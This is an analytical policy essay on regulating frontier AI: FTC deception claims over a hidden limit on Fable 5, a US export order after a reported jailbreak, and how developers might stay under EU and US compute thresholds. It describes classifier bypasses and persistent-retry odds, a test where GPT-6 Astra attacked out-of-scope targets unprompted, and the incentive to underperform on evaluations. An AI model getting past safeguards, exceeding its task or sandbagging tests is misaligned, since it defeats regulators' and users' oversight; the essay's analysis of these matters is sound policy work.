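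Sayyed adds that the FTC is more reluctant to bring a case over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, since deceptive sellers of such products tend to lose business. Many AI services fit that description, but customers cannot easily evaluate an answer that the operator has weakened without telling them.

Evidence of what the company knew could still help the FTC. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need the information to evaluate the product. Anthropic deliberately kept the limit hidden from users, which would make it hard to claim that it did not know this. Knowledge can also affect the remedy. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. If it seeks refunds in court after an administrative order, it must show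 that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

### Unfairness

A practice can also be unfair without deceiving anyone. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Intent is not an element here either, so the test depends on the practice's effects.

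The FTC's best argument would be that customers could not avoid the harm. Customers who did not know which requests were affected could not send those requests to another model. Injury would be much harder to prove. The limit was fully secret for about two days and, by Anthropic's estimate, affected very little traffic. A researcher might have paid for poor answers or wasted time on a bad design, but nobody has documented such a loss.

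Safety would matter again when the benefits are weighed, but as an effect of the limit rather than Anthropic's motive for it. Anthropic could argue that the limit reduced a serious risk and that secrecy spared other users from false alarms. The FTC could answer that the visible version serves the same safety purpose, so the only benefit of hiding the limit is fewer false alarms. On these facts, deception looks like the stronger claim.

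### The FTC's proposal and its 2026 inquiry

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception by AI companies, under an executive order that directed the agency to address state laws requiring changes to AI outputs. According to the Cato Institute, which quotes the proposal, it covers a company whose AI pursues "unexpected objectives" in its answers instead of the goals its users have chosen or would reasonably assume. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds in its summary that a company may avoid deception by making clear that it is putting other objectives first.

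The FTC was mainly concerned with ideological steering, but its wording would also closely fit the hidden limit on Fable 5. Sayyed criticises the FTC for exempting limits imposed for cybersecurity without explaining why consumers would expect them. He argues that a user who runs into an undisclosed safety limit has been steered away from their objective as much as one who gets an ideologically altered answer. He would require disclosure of both or neither, unless evidence shows that consumers expect one and not the other.

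*The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argues that developers make choices at every stage of building a model, so there is no "unaltered" version against which to measure distortion. It also argues that a government that judges which outputs are accurate violates the First Amendment. The first point is weak against a case over Fable 5, because Anthropic had the same model without the hidden limit and compared the two when it tested for distress. A regulator would not have to judge the accuracy of any answer to ask whether the company had switched on an undisclosed limit. The groups also accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims.

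In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations but gave no further details, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the demands covered safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that they sought marketing materials, and that the FTC planned to question top executives and send demands to other companies. The day before Engadget's report, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

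The two outlets linked the demands to incidents in which AI models had broken into websites, and did not mention the hidden limit on Fable 5. Still, the FTC would need records on safeguards and marketing to compare a company's claims with the product it was running. If the demands cover records going back to June, the FTC could also obtain the internal discussions in which Anthropic decided to hide the limit. The FTC could prove deception without those discussions, but they are the best available evidence of whether the company was thinking about safety, competitors or both.

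## One model in two versions: the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, a day after Anthropic revised its account of the hidden limit on AI development work, the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard to Fable 5. Neither side reported any change to the weights, so the episode is a test of whether a safeguard can bring a model below a legal threshold without changing the underlying model.

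### One set of weights, several products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights that could serve more than two products. According to Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. The company could move a customer from one product to another without retraining the model.

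Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5's classifiers stopped the same model from making any progress on such tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks.

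### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official told reporters that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the model as Fable and the company as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. It is odd that the official named Mythos, because Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards and had little to bypass.

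The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

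Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave that last task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

That comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it, although a group of security experts made a similar point in an open letter. Commerce published no technical evidence against it. Even if the comparison is accurate, it shows only that the bypass gave Amazon's researchers nothing they could not have got elsewhere, not how much further a determined attacker could have gone. To find out, a tester would have to keep trying to bypass the safeguards until they held, then compare the results with what Mythos 5 can do.

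On 26 June, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. He allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable to the public for another four days.

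Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and these requests then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, described this as a temporary drawback while Anthropic refined the safeguards. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

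The new classifier is hard to categorise as either an operational limit or capability suppression. Anthropic maintains that the behaviour it blocks was routine defensive work. If so, the classifier added little safety, and Anthropic made Fable 5 do less mainly to get a restriction lifted, which is close to suppression by definition. If Sacks was right about the danger, the classifier is an ordinary safety measure. Either way, the government worked with Anthropic on the change and tested the result. A rule against suppression would penalise companies for such cooperation unless it allowed for reductions agreed openly with a regulator.

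### The legal basis for the order

Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let it require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

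The letter relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first provision fits badly with an order that also covered British and French users, and Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence use it feared.

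Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the second in a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process the statute requires, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against one standard.

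A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what Commerce might have been controlling. Model weights fit the regulations best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would have restricted only the company's foreign employees.

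Commerce might instead have been controlling dangerous outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some instructions for a cyberattack could qualify, but most answers from Fable 5 would not. To justify cutting off every foreign user on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

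The remaining possibility is that any access counts as an export, the reading for which Commerce had the least support. Giving a foreign national in the United States controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company has released the technology or its source code. A customer who sends a question and reads the answer sees neither the weights nor the code. Commerce had also advised that providing computing capacity as a service falls outside the regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill had not become law by November, when Commerce claimed some of that power for chips anyway.

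Commerce could answer that access gives away technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on large numbers of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with much work, recover source code from object code, but the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreign national as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, but Anthropic has weakened it by repeatedly warning that foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models through distillation.

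Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework was at least plausible on its face. But Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. Ordinary users had lost access to the models, over which the department's authority was weakest. Its authority was strongest over the weights, but an order limited to those would have changed nothing for these users.

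Commerce could have avoided some of these problems by adding the weights to its public list of controlled items. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had created an entry for the weights of certain advanced models, which the Trump administration declined to enforce and formally removed in November 2026.

### Weights, deployed system or access

Commerce never published a threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. If it had set one at Mythos 5's level of skill in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, whether Fable 5 was above it would depend on what the regulator classifies.

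Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it is above the line if models are classified by their weights. If deployed systems are classified instead, it is below the line for as long as its safeguards work. Under a rule based on access, the classification depends on who can use the system and what help they can get, so it may differ from one user to another. Under the June order, an American could lawfully have used Fable 5 while a French colleague could not, and they ended up in the same position only because Anthropic could not check nationality.

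Commerce's decisions drew on all of these approaches. A reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order of 12 June, but the order named both models without distinguishing between their safeguards, which suggests classification by weights. The relief of 26 June depended on who the users were. By 30 June the safeguards evidently mattered, since Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that officials wanted assurance that attackers could not easily get around them. Safeguards cannot explain the whole decision, because Commerce also lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic's promises, and its continued consultation with the government over who could have that version, presumably counted too.

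OpenAI faced a similar question with GPT-6 Astra and answered it more clearly. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. Astra's public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The refusals affected what OpenAI was willing to release but did not lower the model's classification.

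The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed an attack on out-of-scope targets that nobody had asked it to carry out, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With the classifiers off, these results are evidence about the model but provide little evidence of what a member of the public could get from the product.

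In the table, the line is Mythos-level cyber skill for Anthropic's products and the Critical level for OpenAI's.

| Product | By weights | By deployed system | By access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Above | Below, while safeguards hold | Public gets safeguarded help only |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Above | Above | Approved users get full cyber help |
| Astra, public version | Above | Below, while refusals hold | Public gets safeguarded help only |
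| Astra, full cyber version | Above | Above | A few testers get full cyber help |

OpenAI wrote its own threshold and chose the consequences of crossing it. A statutory threshold with heavier consequences would give a company more reason to argue that its model's refusals put the model in a lower class. Companies also need to know in advance which classification applies. The Trump administration has since developed a broader framework for AI models, but Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had not released the text by mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

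### Whether safeguards should count

The case for counting safeguards rests first on the risk to the people a rule is meant to protect. A bank whose software has an undiscovered flaw is at risk from what attackers can get a model to do. If Fable 5 gives them no more help than older models already on sale, its release hardly changes that risk, even if its weights could do more in other circumstances. Treating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike would also mean that the public loses a model useful for law, finance and ordinary programming, over a skill that safeguards block in the public version.

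Export rules that take safeguards into account also give companies a reason to build them. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, and it accepted complaints about false alarms as a result. A company would have less reason to do this work if it faced the same licence requirement either way.

However, safeguards protect only the access routes where the operator applies them. Like the 30-minute cap, they offer no protection if someone steals the weights or the developer runs the model internally without limits. Anthropic can also lift them for a customer whenever it chooses, as it does for Glasswing partners.

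Safeguards are also hard to measure. A tester can show that a model has a capability by getting it to perform the task once, but no number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard will always hold. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. If a model's legal status depends on its safeguards, one user who gets past them can suddenly change that status.

That objection is serious, but it supports holding safeguards to a demanding standard more than it supports ignoring them. For duties that concern what the public can do with a product, it is better to classify the deployed system, provided its safeguards are durable. For duties that concern theft or internal use, the classification should be based on the model's weights. Fable 5 could then fall below the threshold for one kind of duty and above the threshold for the other.

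### How durable a safeguard would have to be

Requiring a safeguard that nobody can ever bypass would amount to refusing to count any. Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks by severity instead, under a scheme it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The company designed it to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but a regulator could also use it to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough to count:

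- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it unblocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain should matter most, because a bypass that yields only what other models freely provide has not moved the product across the line. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was a bypass of this kind. But the comparison needs a fixed baseline. If each developer may measure its jailbreaks against whatever its rivals already offer, every release raises the baseline for the next, and the line moves up without a regulator deciding to move it.

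The breadth of a jailbreak matters because Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak may unlock only requests within this margin. If a universal jailbreak is practical for an attacker to use, the safeguard should no longer count, since users who had the jailbreak would in effect be using Mythos 5.

Even a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get past its new classifier lack the detail an attacker would need. Still, a regulator should ask how much useful help a persistent attacker can get before the company notices and closes the account. Monitoring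 is therefore part of the safeguard, and Anthropic keeps customer data from these models for 30 days partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

The safeguard must also stay out of the customer's control. Classifiers could not count as a safeguard if a business customer could turn them off, or if the operator published the weights, because anyone could then run the model without them.

Testing before release will not be enough, because operators keep changing their safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* lists the fallback for biology requests as Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5. An upgrade like this can improve service for people who trigger the classifier by accident, but it also gives stronger help to those who trigger it on purpose. A regulator would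 have to check that the fallback model is below the line, and check again whenever the operator replaces it.

Independent testers would need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair summary, the department's own specialists thought the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter were strong. A rule would have to specify who decides whether a safeguard is strong enough, and how long a company has to repair a bypass before the safeguard no longer counts. The company could have time to repair a narrow bypass with little capability gain while the product stays on sale, but a universal bypass would justify withdrawing the product at once.

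## Training a model below a compute threshold

Anthropic limited Claude Code and Fable 5 after training the models behind them. A developer can also limit a model before training starts, by planning a run that uses less computation than a legal threshold. A jailbreak can't undo that choice, because the weights themselves are less capable than a larger model's would have been. But the developer may be able to recover the lost capability by other means, only some of which count toward the threshold.

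### The lines in the EU, California and New York

The laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

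The Act still applies to a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

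These duties began in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

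California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Developers that train models above it must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls in the EU's strictest class for general-purpose models but below both American thresholds.

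The EU's threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26. The Commission can make the change itself through secondary legislation. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

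### A model sized to fit

For many large language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula that the Commission's guidelines also give:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model reads the token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token.

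Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on it would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU line. With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 8% above it. The total reaches the line at about 111 billion parameters.

The two models would differ little in ability. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from published research that 14.4% more training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement they consider statistically significant. By the same formula, the larger model's 20% extra compute would lower the error by about 2.7%. They also estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs around $100 million. At that rate, the larger model would cost some $1.8 million more to train, and it would need a fifth more computation for every token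 it generated after release. Even without the AI Act, a developer might well decide that the improvement was not worth the money.

The threshold is also imprecise, because providers may use any method of estimating compute that they judge accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore describe a run that used 1.17 × 10^25. Under the guidelines' hardware-based method, providers multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved, known as utilisation. For 5.6 million chip-hours at a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 45% gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while 55% gives 1.1 × 10^25. A developer that wanted a low figure might only have to choose the lower of two defensible assumptions, although the guidelines call for its best judgement.

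### Evidence of why the developer chose the size

As with Claude Code, the best evidence would be in the company's records. Developers reserve chips for a large run well in advance, and the guidelines expect them to estimate the compute before they start. If the engineers compared models of 80, 100 and 120 billion parameters and chose the one with the best balance of quality and running costs, the records support a commercial explanation. If they began with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and looked for the best model under it, the law determined the model's size.

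A run that stops early would be more revealing. Suppose the developer planned to train the 120-billion-parameter model on all 15 trillion tokens but stopped at 13.8 trillion, with the count at 9.9 × 10^24. Stopping would have saved 8% of the training bill and nothing on running the model afterwards, so cost would be a weak explanation. The model might have stopped improving, but that would be visible in the training logs. It would also be revealing if the developer sold the smaller model in Europe and a larger one everywhere else, since a small model saves money in every country.

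Regulators could also compare training compute across developers. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to record it in technical documentation that the Commission can request. If many models fell just below 10^25 FLOP and few just above, some developers probably limited their compute to stay under the threshold. Regulators could not tell from this pattern which developers had done so, because a few models would fall just below the threshold by chance.

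All this depends on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on them. Cloud companies' billing records could provide one now, but they would miss training on chips the developer owns, and no single company's records would cover a run split between several companies. Meters built into the chips would be more thorough, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

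### Adding capability without crossing the line

A law that leads a developer to train a slightly less capable model presumably makes the model slightly less dangerous, unless the developer then makes up the lost capability. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to do that. When they wrote, Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the US government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues note. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, the other American measure Pistillo and Villalobos analysed. Of the rules they examined, only the one in the AI Act is now law.

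**Fine-tuning** is further training of a model, usually on a small, carefully chosen dataset. It typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training and mostly refines existing abilities. But a developer could train a model below the threshold and then do enough general-purpose fine-tuning to amount to a second round of training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, which is their 14.4% rounded up. This would spare the many people who make small changes to public models, but it could miss some important changes. They cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% extra compute.

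The executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 and the AI Act both expressly include it, but the EU rules are weaker when a different company does the work. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Most fine-tuning will not reach that level, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If an unconnected company adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the model with 100 billion parameters, the total rises to 1.19 × 10^25, but the addition is only 32% of the original. By this criterion the second company is not a provider, and the original developer never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant enough to make the second company a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The developer could not use this gap by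 hiring a contractor, since work done on its behalf counts as its own.

**Distillation**, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", can also take place within one company. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related methods can produce a comparable model with up to ten times less compute. That is closer to a maximum than an average. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, and some of their other examples compare model size rather than compute. They suggest either lowering the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold. The tenfold reduction would be simple to apply, but it would also catch students that had gained much less from their teachers.

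The hardest case is a teacher model that the developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only a student that falls below it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this teacher the "Incognito" model. Their second proposal would cover the student, but only if the regulator found out about the teacher.

The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem. Providers must count the compute the teacher used to write training data for the student, including text they later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible, but they need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose 2 trillion of the student's 15 trillion tokens came from a teacher with 500 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher would have used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the student's 9 × 10^24 gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.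 The developer could bring the total back below it by publishing the data, though its rivals could then use the data too.

The guidelines also treat a provider's development of a model after the initial large training run as part of the same model. On that basis, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller versions of a large model remain general-purpose models if the large one was. That reasoning might extend to systemic risk where the developer compresses an existing model. It is harder to apply to a student with a large training run of its own, because the guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training from the compute count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

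Keeping the teacher in-house may not exempt it either. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. Under the guidelines, a company counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. Producing the training data for a commercial student could qualify. The company would then have the systemic-risk duties for the teacher, even though it might not have them for the student.

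**Model expansion** adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, depending on the technique. At a saving of 50%, a developer could match the model with 120 billion parameters using 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. They propose lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. The guidelines require providers to include the compute behind any weights they reuse, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training a model in two halves and counting only one, but the guidelines do not account for the method's efficiency.

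More computing at the time of use can make up for less training, within limits. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Larger increases bring little further benefit except in mathematics and coding. On one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times the training compute. At that rate, the model with 100 billion parameters could catch up with the larger one by making about 30% more attempts at each problem. This figure is rough because the test measured much larger changes and only one kind of task.

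None of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer requests. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert it into an equivalent amount of training, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP but given 1,000 times the usual computation per request would count as if it had been trained with 10^26. They admit that developers may have little reason to avoid the law by training less and computing more per request, since they would pay for the extra computation every time. Their proposal would also be difficult to apply because customers can often choose how long a model reasons, so its legal status could vary from one request to the next.

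| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed correction | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable gain from about 15% extra compute | Count it above 15% | Count all of it if the provider does the work |
| Distillation | Up to 10 times less compute | Cover students of large teachers, or lower the line tenfold | Count private data from the teacher, but not the teacher's training |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the line to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 | Count the original model and the addition |
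| More computing in use | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times the training | Add the equivalent training compute | Do not count it |

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million. This is close to the rule Pistillo and Villalobos wanted for models distilled from large ones.

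### Whether efficient engineering explains the smaller model

A developer accused of sizing a model for the law can reply, with good evidence, that engineers try to build small, cheap models anyway. DeepMind research from 2022 suggested that about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given training budget. The model with 100 billion parameters has 150 tokens per parameter and the larger one has 125, so both are small for the amount of text they learn from. Developers often choose a model smaller than the optimum because it costs less to run for as long as it is on sale. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves say that most models depart from the theoretical optimum for engineering or economic reasons.

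The methods for recovering capability also have ordinary uses. Developers distil models to make them faster and cheaper, and fine-tune them to follow instructions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 4-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, when it combined many attempts at each problem. A regulator that inferred an unlawful purpose from the use of such methods would have to suspect almost every developer.

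But the reply is weaker when a model is very close to the threshold. Running costs can explain why a developer chose 100 billion parameters over 500 billion, but not why a training run stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, since 10^25 is a round number that legislators chose and has no special importance for engineers. In that case, a regulator could reasonably ask the developer for its planning records.

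Efficiency is also a poor argument for lighter duties. If better methods give a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP the abilities that used to require three times as much compute, it is as dangerous as the models the legislators had in mind. Selling it without meeting the extra duties could be avoision in Yew and colleagues' sense. Building an efficient model would not be wrong, but the threshold would no longer identify the models it was meant to cover.

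### Designation below the line and rebuttal above it

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model that has them belongs in the systemic-risk class however little compute went into it. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, dataset size, and input and output types. This is an effects test, because the Commission does not have to show why the developer made the model small.

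A developer below the line still has an advantage. Unless the Commission adopts further criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to discover a capable small model itself. When it designates a model for having equivalent capabilities, the systemic-risk duties begin only once it has informed the provider. A provider that crosses the line without notifying the Commission, by contrast, has those duties from the time it crosses and can be fined. Staying just below the line may therefore delay the duties, even if it does not avoid them permanently. After six months, a provider with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

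The model with 100 billion parameters may not qualify for designation. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones available, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as the technology improves. A model that would have been among the most advanced in 2023 could fall well short in 2026 while being just as dangerous. An early draft of SB 1047 instead used a fixed standard, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard would have covered efficient models as they caught up, but eventually it would also have covered a great many ordinary ones. The final bill replaced it with a fixed amount of compute and a minimum cost.

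A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider must supply the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the model with 120 billion parameters, at 8% over, would be a natural candidate. This option gives a developer that wants the larger model for commercial reasons less reason to settle for the smaller one.

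The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to stop classifying a model as one with systemic risk, though a provider may rely on them to show that it is managing the risks. The EU would therefore base this classification of a product like Fable 5 on the underlying model, not on what its filters let through.

Because the presumption can be contested, a developer no longer has to keep its compute below 10^25 if it can show that the model performs poorly. This gives it an incentive to get poor results, and much of the evidence will come from tests it runs itself. The Commission can reverse its decision if the information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, but to discover that, it would need to know how hard the developer had tried to get good results.

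## Safety tests that understate what a model can do

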